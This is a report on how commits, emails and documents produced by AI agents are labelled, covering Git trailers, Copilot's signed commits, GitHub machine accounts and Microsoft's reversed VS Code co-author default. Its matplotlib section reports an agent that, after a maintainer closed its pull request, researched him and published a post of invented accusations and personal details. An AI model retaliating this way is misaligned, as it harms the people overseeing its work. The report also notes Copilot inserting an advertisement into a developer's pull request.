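# Labelling commits, emails and documents produced by AI agents

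## What an authorship label is and where it is kept

An authorship label is a statement, attached to a piece of work, that an AI produced it or helped to produce it. This report covers labels on the output of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task by taking several actions on their own, such as editing files, saving changes to a program's code or sending email. Much of that output reaches people who never saw the agent at work. Some tools add a label unless the user turns it off, some projects and laws require one, and some users tell their agents never to add one.

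Suppose a developer called Priya asks an agent to fix a program that makes her firm's invoices come out a cent wrong, email the customer who complained, and write a one-page report for the accounts department. Each of the three results has several places for a label. The email could come from an address that plainly belongs to an agent, end with a sentence about how it was written, or carry a line in the technical header that mail programs normally hide. The report could have a notice on its first page or an entry in the file's properties. The change to the program has the most places for a label, but understanding them requires some knowledge of how programmers store their work.

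### The parts of a commit

Git is the version-control system that most software projects use: it keeps the history of a folder of files, which programmers call a repository. Each step in that history is a commit, a recorded set of changes with a message that describes them. Priya's might look like this (the names and the agent are invented):

```
commit 4e1f0c2
Author:  Priya Nair <priya@example.com>
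Commit:  Tom Berg <tom@example.com>

    Round sales tax per line, not per invoice

    Totals were a cent off when an invoice had several lines.

    Co-authored-by: ExampleAgent <agent@example.com>
```

A Git commit's author is whoever originally wrote the change, and its committer is whoever last applied it. In the example in Git's *Viewing the Commit History*, an outsider sends a change to a project and a core member applies it, so the outsider is credited as the author and the core member as the committer.

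Neither field proves who did the work, because both come from settings on the computer. According to the manual for Git's commit command, Git looks first for certain environment variables, then for a name and address in its configuration, and finally falls back on the computer's user name. By convention people enter a personal name, but Git does not require one, and it does not use the name for authentication. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports that most agents that can commit simply run Git from the command line on the developer's behalf. Unless the tool overrides the settings, the commit then bears Priya's name, even if she wrote none of it. An option on the commit command can just as easily put any other name in the author field.

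The message follows the two names. Its first line serves as a title, and the description comes after a blank line. The message may end with one or more trailers, which are lines of the form "Name: value" that software can read. The Git manual compares them to the header lines of an email. Git recognises trailers by their position and shape and has commands to add and extract them, so a short script can list every commit in a project's history that carries a particular trailer. Trailers are much older than AI agents. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, end their changes with a Signed-off-by trailer, by which the person submitting a change vouches that it is a legitimate contribution.

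Co-authored-by is the most important trailer for AI. GitHub, the website that hosts a large share of the world's software projects, introduced it for groups of people, so that "every author gets attribution" (*Commit together with co-authors*). Coding tools now put their own names in the same line. Adding the line takes no special permission. The steps in GitHub's *Creating a commit with multiple authors or on behalf of an organization* amount to finding out which email address the co-author wants to use and typing the line at the end of the message, and none requires the co-author to confirm having taken part. Other trailers, such as Assisted-by, record AI help without calling the AI an author.

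A developer can easily delete a trailer. Git has an option that replaces the latest commit with a corrected version and opens the old message for editing, so someone fixing a spelling mistake can also remove the trailer. Rewriting a commit after other people have copied it causes them trouble, so most such changes happen before the developer shares the work.

### Pull requests and merging

Priya's fix sits on a branch, a separate line of history, until someone decides whether to accept it into the firm's program. On GitHub, the project makes that decision through a pull request, which is a request to accept a set of commits. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, it brings together a description with comments and reviews, the commits, the results of automatic tests, and a line-by-line view of the changes. A maintainer, the person who decides what a project accepts, reads these, may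 ask for changes, and then merges the request or turns it down.

A pull request has more places for a label than a commit does: the account that opened it, the description, the comments, the branch name, and the coloured category tags that GitHub also calls labels. Robbes and colleagues found that some agents put their own name at the start of every branch they create, and that others tag their pull requests.

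The way a maintainer merges a pull request determines what enters the project's permanent history, and GitHub's *Pull request merges* describes the options. An ordinary merge keeps every commit unchanged. "Rebase and merge" re-creates each commit on the main branch with the same message but new committer information. A squash merge replaces all the commits with one new commit, and GitHub proposes a message that the maintainer can edit. Depending on the project's settings, the proposed message uses the pull request's title, its description or the old commit messages. The trailer on Priya's commit therefore reaches the main history after a squash merge only if the new message includes it.

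### Three places for a label

Across the commit, the email and the report, the possible labels fall into three groups according to where they sit.

Some labels are part of the sender's identity. The main example is a bot account, which belongs to a program and is shown as such. Several agents have their own GitHub accounts, and a developer can assign a task to one as if to a colleague. An email address reserved for an agent also works as a label. Setting up such an account once labels everything the agent does through it, but not what the agent does through a person's account. The author field of a commit looks like an identity too, but it is only text inside the commit, separate from GitHub's accounts.

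Other labels are part of the work itself, such as the trailer in a commit message, the sentence at the foot of an email, or the notice on the first page of a report. Readers can see these labels without special software, and the labels stay with the work when somebody forwards the email or copies the repository. Anyone who can edit the work can also remove them.

Other labels are stored with the work but outside the part that people read. A familiar example is file metadata, such as the properties a word processor keeps with a document. Commits can have git notes, which are text attached to a commit but stored outside it. Adding a note doesn't change the commit, so someone can add one long after the commit was made. The weakness of notes is that, according to the Git manual, Git copies them to a rewritten commit only if the user has specified which notes to copy, and that setting has no default.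 For web pages, *AI Content Disclosure Header* (Abaris, 2026) proposes a line that the server sends ahead of the page, giving the presence and degree of AI-generated content in a form meant for browsers, bots and archives.

Email has had a label of this kind for two decades. Moore (2004), in *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, defined the Auto-Submitted header, which marks a message as the product of an automatic process. Its value is "auto-generated" for messages like scheduled notices, "auto-replied" for automatic answers, and "no" for mail from a human. The header fits AI agents imperfectly because it records how a message was submitted and leaves open who composed it. If the agent drafts the email to the customer and Priya reads it and presses send, she has submitted it by hand, so under Moore's rules it should not carry the header, even though the agent wrote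 it. Chuang and Gustafsson (2026), two Google engineers, propose a header for agents in an early draft, *Agent Attribution Header Fields*. Their header, Agent-of, marks a message as sent by an agent and gives the email address of the human responsible for it.

Many signs that an agent was involved are not labels. For example, many repositories hold a file of instructions for a particular coding agent, which is good evidence that somebody set the agent up but does not label any particular commit. Writing style can also be a sign. *LLM Email Discussions* (Farrell and Feng, 2026) lists some of the "tells" of AI-written mail, including excessive positivity. A recipient who notices these is inferring that AI wrote the message, since the sender has not said so.

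A watermark is a hidden statistical or visual pattern in the content itself. The model or the system around it adds the pattern while generating the content, for instance by slightly favouring certain words over equally good ones throughout a text. Like a trailer, a watermark is inside the work, but Priya cannot see it, delete it as she would a line of text, or add it by hand to something she wrote herself. Readers cannot see it either, and need a detector designed for that pattern. Light editing that would remove a notice can leave a watermark in place, but heavy rewriting can destroy it.

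### What people want labels for

The clearest statements of what authorship labels are for come from an argument among Linux kernel developers in the summer of 2025, reported on the Linux news site LWN in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025). One developer, Mark Brown, expected people to use AI tools whatever the rules were, and wanted them to be open about it so that reviewers could take it into account. The most immediate use of a label is to direct a reviewer's attention. A maintainer with forty changes to read and time for ten might look at an agent's work differently from a trusted colleague's.

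If that were the only use, the label could be dropped after the merge. Jakub Kicinski agreed, arguing that information about tools was "only relevant during the review" and that keeping it in the permanent record amounted to free advertising for the companies that make them. Others wanted to keep the record for later use. Kees Cook at first favoured leaving tools out of the trailers, but came to accept that including them would help if the project ever had to find every change a particular tool had made. Steve Rostedt raised the possibility of one tool repeatedly introducing the same kinds of bugs, and Laurent Pinchart raised copyright problems. Tracing such problems only works if the label is still there years later, in a searchable form. Much of the disagreement about where a label should go arises because people have different uses in mind.

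A label is less clearly useful for establishing responsibility. Sasha Levin, the kernel developer whose own AI-written change had set off much of the debate, argued that "AI doesn't send patches on its own - humans do". On that view, the Signed-off-by line, which names a person, already settles who must answer for a change, and a label with only the tool's name adds nothing on that question. But when an agent sends email without human involvement, the recipient may have no idea whom to complain to. Chuang and Gustafsson designed the Agent-of header so that a person who gets unwanted mail from an agent can write to its owner.

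Researchers want labels so they can count the changes agents make. Code completion, the earlier kind of AI help that finishes a line or block as the programmer types, leaves no mark in a repository. Robbes and colleagues describe how studies of its effects relied on crude substitutes, such as comparing code from before and after the release of GitHub's Copilot in 2021, or searching for developers who mentioned ChatGPT. Labelled commits let researchers examine agents' work one change at a time.

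The same labels can be used to filter out agents' work. A study of how humans write software needs to remove commits that humans did not write, and a company collecting text to train a model may want to remove text written by agents. Moore also had filtering in mind for Auto-Submitted, so that automatic messages could be kept out of places where nobody wants them. A maintainer reviewing a change can make sense of a vaguely worded sentence in its description, but a filter needs a label in a fixed format and treats every unlabelled item as human work.

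### Present, true, acted on

An authorship label can be a bot account, a co-author line, the Linux kernel's Assisted-by tag, a line-by-line record of AI authorship, a notice in an agent's email, or a mark that European or Chinese law requires. For all of these, three questions keep coming up: whether the label is there, whether it is true, and whether anyone acts on it.

A missing label is weak evidence that a human did the work. Robbes and colleagues give several ordinary reasons why an agent's commit might not carry one. Some agents do not sign their commits. Some cannot commit, so the developer does it by hand. Others sign by default but have a setting that turns signing off, and some repositories contain instructions telling the agent never to sign. Only the setting and the instructions involve any wish to hide the AI's part.

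Nearly all authorship labels are text that a person or program chose to write, so they can be false. Chuang and Gustafsson call their own header "simply a claim by the sender" and require receiving systems to check a cryptographic signature before relying on it. The signature ties the header to the domain that signed the message, but it cannot show that an agent wrote the email. Even an accurate label may give the reader little information. The co-author line on Priya's commit would look the same whether the agent had written the whole fix or corrected one variable name, and the kernel developers in Corbet's account had not agreed how much help from a tool requires disclosure.

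Programs can act on the Auto-Submitted header. Moore's document includes a model of an out-of-office program, with a rule against replying to any message that carries the header, which keeps two such programs from answering each other forever. The Co-authored-by trailer has no such rule. GitHub built it to give credit, and shows the co-author in the pull request and the contribution graph. Any other use depends on a maintainer reading to the bottom of the commit message or someone writing a script to look for the trailer.

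## Bot accounts and agents that act through a person's account on GitHub

GitHub makes a coding agent, which it first named Copilot coding agent and had renamed Copilot cloud agent by April 2026. When a user gives it a task, it works in the background on GitHub's computers and opens a pull request with the result. GitHub runs both the agent and the website where people review its work, so it knows who started each job and can put that person's name on the result.

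### What Copilot's commits record

Suppose Priya hands the invoice bug to Copilot. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, every commit from the agent has Copilot as its author and the person who set the task as co-author. This reverses the earlier example, where Priya was the author and the tool appeared in the trailer. Since March 2026, each commit message also has an Agent-Logs-Url trailer that links to the session log, the record of the agent's work on that task.

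Tom, who reviews the change, can use the author field to separate Copilot's commits from everyone else's, and the co-author line to find out whom to ask about the task. GitHub adds the co-author line because Priya started the job, so it doesn't show whether she checked all the code or never opened it. It may credit someone who typed only one sentence of instructions.

The session log probably helps Tom most. If Copilot has changed a file that seems unrelated to sales tax, he or a later auditor can look up why. The log also helps with the copyright worries raised in the Linux debate. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026), when the agent generates code that matches code in a public repository, the log highlights the match and links to the original, so a reader can find out which licence applies. Companies can set a Copilot policy to block suggestions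 that match public code, but the coding agent can only highlight matches, not block them. Even at a company with this policy, a reviewer therefore has to open the log to find matching code.

Anyone who copies the repository gets the link but not the log, which stays on GitHub. GitHub describes the link as permanent, but it is useful only to people who can open the log, and only while GitHub keeps the log.

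### Forged Copilot commits

Anybody can put Copilot's name in the author field of a commit. In a June blog post, the developer safnet (2025) describes copying the agent's identity from a real commit to a handmade one. On GitHub the forgery looked like Copilot's work, but it lacked the green "Verified" badge, which GitHub shows when a commit carries a valid digital signature. The missing badge was little help in spotting a fake at the time, because the real agent could not sign its commits either. The developer had to turn off the repository's rule requiring signatures before accepting the agent's genuine pull request.

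GitHub closed this gap in April 2026. According to its *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), the agent now signs every commit, and the badge shows that the agent made the commit and that nobody has tampered with it. A commit on a Copilot branch that names Copilot as its author but has no badge now deserves suspicion. However, the signature covers only one commit, so it does not carry over to the new commit that a squash merge creates.

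### Agents that use the developer's own account

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex usually work through the developer's own account. The agent runs Git with the developer's settings, so its commits carry the developer's name. It uploads commits and opens pull requests with the login stored on the developer's computer, so GitHub shows the developer as the person who opened the pull request. A command the agent ran looks the same to GitHub as one the developer typed.

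Signing does not solve this problem. If Priya has set Git to sign her commits automatically, the agent's commits can carry her signature too, and GitHub will show them as Verified. The badge confirms that the commit was signed with Priya's key, but not whether she or the agent made it.

The same fix therefore looks like Copilot's work if Copilot makes it and like Priya's if Claude Code makes it, unless the tool adds a trailer or she mentions it. In searches run in October 2025, Robbes and colleagues found Claude listed as the author of only about 38,000 commits, while Anthropic's no-reply address, which Claude Code mostly puts in the co-author line, matched about 2.7 million. Codex's address matched just 305 commits, but branch names beginning with "codex/" had about 2.1 million matches, so a search of only author and co-author lines would have found almost no trace of Codex.

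An agent's text can end up under a person's name even when the agent has its own identity. TechSpot reported that a coworker of Zach Manson, an Australian developer, used Copilot to fix a typo in one of Manson's pull requests. Copilot also inserted a line advertising Raycast, a productivity app. Manson at first suspected that something had compromised the code or Copilot's training data. GitHub later switched the feature off, but until then a reader could easily have taken the advertisement for Manson's own words.

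### GitHub's rules for machine accounts

A developer who wants to keep an agent's work separate can give the agent its own GitHub account. Under the terms of service in force since 27 April 2026, a human must create every account. An individual may set up a "machine account" by accepting the terms on its behalf and providing a valid email address. The owner may use it only for automated tasks, and may have only one free machine account in addition to a free personal one.

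Several people may direct a machine account, but its owner is "ultimately responsible for the machine's actions". Owners of ordinary accounts are similarly responsible for all activity under their accounts, including content that somebody else posts. If Claude Code leaves a rude comment through Priya's account, she is responsible for it under GitHub's terms, whether or not she saw it.

These rules establish who is responsible to GitHub for a machine account, but they do little to help a stranger find out whose machine has contacted them. A real name is optional for most free accounts, and the account rules do not require the owner to put a name on the machine's profile or to state there that the account belongs to a machine.

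GitHub gives any program registered as a GitHub app a name ending in "[bot]". Nobody can imitate this with an ordinary account, because ordinary usernames cannot contain square brackets. Machine accounts are ordinary accounts in this respect, so they get no suffix. Matplotlib's *GitHub statistics for 3.10.5* (2025), a list of contributors to a Python library for drawing charts, includes names of both kinds. Dependabot, a program that updates the outside code a project relies on, appears as "dependabot[bot]". "Lumberbot (aka Jack)" has no suffix, and a reader can recognise it as a program only because somebody chose a helpful name. The suffix is therefore good evidence that an account belongs to a program, but its absence is weak evidence that the account belongs to a person.

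An account label shows which credentials somebody used, but not who wrote the text. A person with a bot's login can post by hand under the bot's name, and an agent can post under a person's. A dispute in February 2026 centred on this problem, as almost everyone agreed which account had acted but no outsider could be sure who had written the words.

### The matplotlib incident

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, which gets about 130 million downloads a month. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he explains that the project was receiving a surge of poor contributions from people using coding agents. It had responded by requiring that all new code have a human in the loop who could show that they understood the changes.

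An account called crabby-rathbun then opened a pull request under the persona "MJ Rathbun", replacing one array operation with a faster equivalent in three files. The agent's own log, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), reports that the change cut running time by 36 per cent, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. The maintainers had marked the problem as a "good first issue", a small task set aside for newcomers to learn on. Shambaugh closed the request, saying the task was for human contributors.

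The account disclosed that it was an AI, but GitHub's interface did not mark it as one, and its name had no "[bot]" suffix. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that its profile displayed crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, which people associate with OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents on one's own computer (Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a short post with the same title as Shambaugh's). According to Mossdorf, in *WTF*, a report for the German news site heise, Shambaugh's closing comment cited the account's website as evidence that it was an OpenClaw agent. A maintainer who followed the link to the website could therefore find the disclosure, and Shambaugh acted on it.

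The log lists the agent's next steps under the heading "Counterattack". The agent used GitHub's command-line tool to look up Shambaugh's profile and past contributions, and found that the project had accepted a 25 per cent speedup from him. It then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity, and linked to it in a comment on the closed pull request. Shambaugh writes that the post also presented invented details as fact and used personal information from elsewhere on the internet. The agent published an apology the next day, but kept submitting code to other projects. Larson (2026), in *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers*, estimated from the agent's website that the agent had been running for at most four days when it wrote the attack.

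Finding the owner was much harder than finding out that the account belonged to an agent. The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026) reports that its journalists wrote to the Gmail address associated with the account and had received no answer. A GitHub spokesperson pointed them to the rule that the holder of a machine account is responsible for what it does, but GitHub did not specify whether the holder must have a working public email address or reply to enquiries. Shambaugh said that whoever deployed an agent is responsible for it in theory, but in practice nobody can find out whose computer it is running on. No company could switch the agent off either, because OpenClaw runs on people's own machines.

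Shambaugh publicly asked the agent's owner to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred. To rule out impostors, he asked anyone claiming to be the owner to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove that the person controlled the account without revealing their name, and an account label can't do much more than that.

Six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. According to Shambaugh, the operator described the agent as a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, to protect the operator's personal data, and switched between AI models from several providers so that no single company could see everything it did. Shambaugh found a few clues to the operator's location and background but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. *Incident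 1373* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the deployer as unknown.

### Who wrote the attack?

The operator denied ordering the post or reading it before publication, and reported giving the agent very little guidance, mostly replies of five to ten words. When the agent mentioned a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually told it to respond without asking.

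Some of the best evidence on this question exists because the agent had its own account. A reader showed Shambaugh how to extract the account's activity from GitHub, and he found that it had acted at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours without a break. The attack came eight hours in. A person is very unlikely to have typed everything by hand, but someone could still have been giving orders. A single message to the agent during those eight hours would have left the pattern unchanged, and no such messages are public except any the operator chose to share. Willison similarly noted that an OpenClaw agent might well do this by itself, but that it is also trivial to tell one to do it.

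Shambaugh put the odds at 75 per cent that the agent wrote the post without the operator's instruction or approval, 20 per cent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 per cent that a human was pretending to be an AI. On the last possibility, Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study which estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54 per cent of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A bot label can also be false, since a person can easily set up an account with crab emoji and a robot persona.

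His estimates look reasonable, though they rely partly on statements from an anonymous person with an interest in playing down their own part. The answer matters less for responsibility, because the terms make the owner of a machine account answerable for its actions even if the owner didn't order them.

The agent's account later posted a comment disputing this, on the grounds that a boss can retrain or dismiss a subordinate, while an operator can do little except add a note to the agent's instructions, and that the operator's guidance had come only after the attack. This is a poor argument, because an operator can turn the agent off. Shambaugh asked for that, and by his last post on the affair the account was no longer active. The comment also suggested that the agent had deployed itself, which Shambaugh thought too confused to rely on. If the agent had registered its own GitHub account,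 it would have broken the rule that a human must create every account. If the operator registered it, the rules on machine accounts applied, and an identifiable person was responsible to GitHub, though nobody else could see who it was.

### Whether agents should have accounts of their own

The strongest practical reason to give an agent a separate account is to limit what it can do. Priya's account can probably change many things at her firm that an agent fixing invoices doesn't need to touch, and an agent that uses her login may get all of that access. An agent with its own account can be given access to only one repository.

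Repository owners can set rules on GitHub, such as requiring a signature on every commit. Before Copilot could sign commits, GitHub automatically disabled it in any repository with that rule. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* (2025) describes the fix, which lets owners exempt Copilot from a chosen rule while still applying the rule to code from humans. Owners can only make this exception if the agent has its own identity, because an agent that acts through a person's account is subject to the same rules as that person.

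Separate accounts also make audits and shutdowns easier. Shambaugh could reconstruct the 59 hours without guessing which actions were the agent's, because the account's history didn't mix them with its operator's. GitHub or a project can also block a misbehaving agent's account without locking out a person. An agent that uses Priya's login is harder to cut off, unless she has given it a separate key that she can cancel.

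The first objection to separate accounts for agents is the cost and the upkeep. Someone who runs five agents and wants an account for each exceeds the free allowance of one machine account. Somebody also has to look after each account's email address, login and permissions. A company's paid plan limits how many personal accounts can have access, so an extra account for a program may take up a paid seat. For a developer who wants help with one small bug, it is much easier to use the account that is already logged in.

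A more serious objection is that a separate account can hide the person behind the agent. When Claude Code opens a pull request from Priya's account, a reviewer may not know that an AI wrote it, but does know whom to hold responsible. In the matplotlib case, the reviewer knew that an AI was involved but had nobody to complain to. Linux developers raised the same problem with labels that name only a tool. The same choice arises when agents send email, either from their own address or from a person's mailbox.

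Copilot's scheme avoids much of this trade-off by recording the agent as author and the person as co-author. This would be hard to do as reliably with outside agents. GitHub can identify who gave Copilot the task because that person was logged in, whereas an OpenClaw agent on somebody's home computer could put any name in the co-author line.

After the incident, Shambaugh called for policy on identifying AI agents, tracing their owners and holding operators liable, and for platforms to be required to enforce it. As a modest first step, GitHub could require every machine account to be marked as one and to have a working contact address. Owners who already follow the rules would probably comply. The requirement would be harder to enforce on people who run an agent through an ordinary account without declaring it, because that account looks to GitHub like any other person's.

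## Co-author lines added by coding tools, and the VS Code reversal of 2026

When an agent works through a developer's own account, a trailer at the end of the commit message is often the only sign in the project's history that the agent took part. The coding tool usually adds this line, and how it does so affects when the line appears, when it is missing and how often it is false.

### How a tool writes the line

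Many agents add the line because their makers instruct the model to do so in the system prompt, the standing text that a tool puts before the user's request. According to its *attribution* page, Seal, a small coding tool, has a system prompt that includes an instruction to end every commit message with a Co-Authored-By line naming Seal. Users can turn off a setting to remove the instruction, and the model then doesn't add the line.

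This kind of label depends on a model following an instruction, and the model can overlook that instruction or receive another that contradicts it. Some users deliberately give a contradicting instruction. For example, a developer posting as jb_briant on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, described giving Claude a rule to stop marking commits. Conversely, Maher's *How to Disable Claude Code Attribution* mentions a known bug in which Claude Code occasionally adds its line even when the user has turned it off.

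The other method uses ordinary code that runs when a commit is made. Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code), works this way. When a developer commits from inside the editor, its code checks whether AI contributed to the changes and, if so, adds the trailer to the message. The check runs every time, but deciding whether to add the trailer is harder than it is for an agent committing its own work, which always involves AI. In VS Code a person makes the commit, so the editor has to work out whether any of the changed text came from an AI.

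### Defaults and off switches

Claude Code labels its commits unless the user turns the label off. By default the trailer names the particular Claude model that made the commit, according to DeployHQ's *Claude Code Git & Source Control*. A copy of the settings published by brewpirate gives the default text, which has a "Generated with Claude Code" line followed by a trailer such as this one:

```
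Co-Authored-By: Claude Sonnet 4.6 <noreply@anthropic.com>
```

Naming the model helps with the tracing that some Linux developers wanted. Claude Code also adds a "Generated with Claude Code" line to pull request descriptions. When a session runs in the cloud or the user controls it remotely, Claude Code adds a link to the session, much as Copilot's commits link to its logs.

The setting for turning attribution off has changed several times. VelvetShark explains that a single line, `"attribution": false`, removes all of this from version 2.1.281 of Claude Code onwards. Older versions reject that line and ignore the user's entire settings file, so their users have to blank the commit text and the pull request text separately. A still older setting, `includeCoAuthoredBy`, is deprecated. None of these settings changes existing commits. To change those, a developer has to rewrite the history,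 as jb_briant reported doing.

Someone other than the commit's named author may switch the label off. Anthropic's *Claude Code settings* describes both global and project-level settings, and Maher notes that the project's settings override the user's own. A firm could therefore blank the label's text in a project's settings file, and Priya's commits to that project would carry no label even if she had never thought about it.

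OpenAI's Codex began labelling commits later. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (2026) says that until early 2026 its commits "looked exactly like human-authored work", which fits the tiny number of Codex addresses that Robbes and colleagues found in October 2025. A later guide by Vaughan (2026) dates the change to 17 February 2026 and describes it as an instruction in the prompt, on by default. But according to OpenAI's *Sample Configuration*, the setting `commit_attribution` takes effect only when a separate feature called `codex_git_commit` is on. If the feature is on and the setting is unchanged, Codex credits "Codex" at a no-reply OpenAI address. An empty value disables the line, as OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* confirms. A Codex commit with no label may therefore come from a developer who blanked the setting or from one who never had the feature on.

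The setting also accepts any other text. The sample value in OpenAI's file is "Jane Doe", with a matching email address. A user who entered a colleague's details instead would credit that colleague with code that Codex wrote.

Some tools, such as the coding agent Crush, let the user choose what kind of credit the line gives. Crush used to have a yes-or-no switch for the co-author line. Amolith's commit *feat(config): migrate deprecated co_authored_by* replaced the switch with a choice of trailer style and converted old settings, so that "yes" became the co-author style and "no" became none. The commit itself ends with "Assisted-by: Claude Sonnet 4.5 via Crush".

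### What happened in VS Code

VS Code got its setting, `git.addAICoAuthor`, on 4 March 2026. According to Microsoft's *February 2026 (version 1.110)* (2026), it has three values:

- `off` adds no trailer.
- `chatAndAgent` adds one for code that came from Copilot Chat or from Copilot working as an agent.
- `all` adds one for any AI-generated code, including inline completions, which a programmer accepts with the Tab key.

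The default was `off`. The setting affected only commits made from inside VS Code, so a developer who typed Git commands in a terminal never saw the line.

In April, Courtney Webster, a product manager at Microsoft, submitted pull request 310226, which changed the default from `off` to `all`. Dmitriy Vasyura, a member of the VS Code team, reviewed it and merged it on 16 April, according to It's FOSS. The Decoder reports that he approved it without any description and merged it immediately. Penligent notes that in the first version of the pull request, the fallback value in the running code did not fully match the new declared default.

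Reports disagree about when users received the change. TechRadar dates it to March, when the setting was added but switched off. The new default reached users in version 1.117, released on 22 April, but Microsoft's release notes, *Visual Studio Code 1.117* (2026), do not mention the co-author line. Microsoft announced the default a week later in *Visual Studio Code 1.118* (2026), under the heading "Copilot added as a Git co-author by default", and described it as covering "chat and agent workflows", which is narrower than `all`. Mossdorf likewise reports that the setting was `chatAndAgent` in a brief test of version 1.118 for heise. Version 1.119, released on 6 May, returned the default to `off`, its third value in three weekly releases. Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.119* (2026) does not mention the reversal.

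Users worked out from their own commits what triggered the co-author line. adithyassekhar, whose complaint started the long discussion *VS Code v1.117.0 automatically adds GitHub Copilot as your co author*, at first reported not using Copilot at all, but had accepted an inline suggestion that fixed a typo in a list of changes. Another user got the line after autocomplete changed one variable name. A third, bcye, ran a test and found no line when autocomplete was off or unused. Letting Copilot write the commit message didn't add the line either. Under `all`, though, accepting even a small inline suggestion was enough to list Copilot as a co-author.

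Those labels were accurate by the setting's definition, even if they looked silly, but others were false. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* reports that the line appeared even for people who had set `chat.disableAIFeatures`, which is meant to turn off all AI functions in the editor. Microsoft later explained, in a statement quoted by commenters under extesy's post *Update on "Co-authored-by: Copilot" in commit messages*, that a bug had attributed "non-Copilot code completions to Copilot". Editors have long been able to complete variable names without AI, and mistaking those completions for Copilot's would explain how people with no AI running got an AI co-author.

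Vasyura apologised on Hacker News for turning the feature on "without sufficient upfront validation", and agreed that it should not run when AI features are disabled or report changes that AI had not made. A later GitHub comment, reproduced in a FreeBSD forum thread titled *VS Code inserting 'Co-Authored-by Copilot' into commits regardless of usage*, promised more tests before the default changes again. Vasyura also said that the bug, not the backlash, was the reason for the reversal. Many readers didn't believe this, and they had some reason, because Microsoft's accounts of its testing conflicted. Vasyura had written that the team caught the bug internally, but the later statement said that testing had not found it. If the earlier version is right, Microsoft shipped a feature that it knew would put false statements in other people's records.

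Some of those co-author lines are permanent unless somebody removes them. In the code repository of 3GPP, which writes the technical standards for mobile phones, *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code* is a request to remove the Copilot line from a single commit and restore the proper message. Since that means replacing the commit, most developers who got a stray line have probably left it there.

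### What false labels do to accurate ones

False labels make accurate ones with the same wording less useful. Suppose Priya's firm makes 1,000 commits in a month, and an agent wrote a substantial part of 100 of them. If the tools label only those 100, Tom can trust every label he sees. But suppose the editor also labels a fifth of the other 900, because someone accepted a suggested comma or because of a bug. That adds 180 false labels, so only 100 of the 280 are on agents' work. Precision (the share of flagged items that are AI-made) falls from 100 per cent to about 36 per cent. If Tom uses the label to decide which changes to read most carefully, he will spend most of that time on his colleagues' own code.

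The share of labels that are false depends on how common AI use is. In an invented example, if agents made 700 of a project's 1,000 commits, and a tool labelled all of those plus a fifth of the other 300, 60 labels would be false and about 92 per cent would be correct. Where nobody uses AI, every label is false. Careless labelling therefore does most harm in projects and companies that restrict AI, where people are also likely to take a label most seriously.

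The trailer's text doesn't help distinguish the two kinds, because the commit message doesn't record the editor's version or how the setting was configured. Anyone studying Copilot's share of commits from late April and early May 2026 has to treat the line as doubtful, as well as in commits made after 6 May by people who were slow to update.

False labels can also help developers hide their use of AI. A commenter in a PieFed discussion of *This could cost people their jobs* pointed out that a developer whose code did come from an AI could now blame the editor for the co-author line. That excuse would be hard to disprove from the commit alone.

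VS Code also misses many AI contributions. It adds no co-author line to commits made outside the editor, even when Copilot contributed heavily, and it cannot reliably detect whether pasted text came from a chatbot in a browser. Lowering the threshold to catch every accepted suggestion fixes neither problem and adds false positives.

The default matters because most people never open the settings. When it was `off`, the absence of the line from a VS Code commit was nearly uninformative, because few Copilot users would have looked for a way to declare their use. Changing the default to `all` made the line's presence nearly uninformative instead. Of the three values, `chatAndAgent` is the most defensible default, since people who ask Copilot to write code in a chat window know they have done so and wouldn't be surprised to see it recorded. It would still have needed working detection and a line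 that developers could see before committing.

### Consent, employers, advertising and copyright

VS Code did not meet that last condition. According to It's FOSS, the editor added the trailer after the developer had finished the message, so the trailer did not appear in the message box. Adithyassekhar noticed it only once the commits were in a pull request. A commit carries its author's name, so a developer can reasonably expect the message to go out as written. Showing the line in the message box, where anyone could delete it, would have answered most of this objection, even with the same default.

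Employers can also read a commit history. Windows Central quotes a user called PufPufPuf2, who worried that the line "could cost people their jobs" by making it look as if they had used an AI tool their company hadn't approved. The reports don't describe anyone who was disciplined for this, but the fear is reasonable, because an employee accused of it would have to prove they hadn't used the tool when their own commits indicated that they had.

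Many critics saw the line as advertising. Peyton, commenting on extesy's post, called it the modern "Intel Inside" sticker. Others compared it to "Sent from my iPhone" in emails, which peyton thought too kind because the iPhone line doesn't indicate who wrote the message. The charge of advertising was more credible because Copilot had already inserted the Raycast advertisement into Zach Manson's pull request, and some Linux kernel developers had made a similar complaint about tool names in trailers. Several people suspected that Microsoft wanted a larger count of Copilot commits to show investors. Nobody produced evidence for that, and Microsoft could have chosen a default of `all` for publicity or for thoroughness.

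A Hacker News user called lightdot asked Vasyura whether the line meant that Microsoft considered itself a co-author, and whether it claimed any rights in the code. The line is poor evidence of such a claim, since anyone can add one. But in countries where copyright protects only what a human wrote, an opponent in a lawsuit could cite the line as a sign that part of the code has no protection, and a developer who had written all of it would have to dispute their own commit message.

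Vasyura said Microsoft wanted "to support functionality that some customers expect" for AI-generated code, and that many similar tools do the same. There is clearly some demand for labels. In the same discussions, silverwind argued that it is helpful to know whether a pull request had AI assistance and recommended naming the model and version too, and k4rli wanted projects written mostly by AI to be easy to recognise. But customers who expected labels could have turned on the setting that had existed since March, and a company could have told its staff to do so. Lightdot rightly asked what evidence Microsoft had that users in general expected the line, since a default applies to everyone who doesn't change it.

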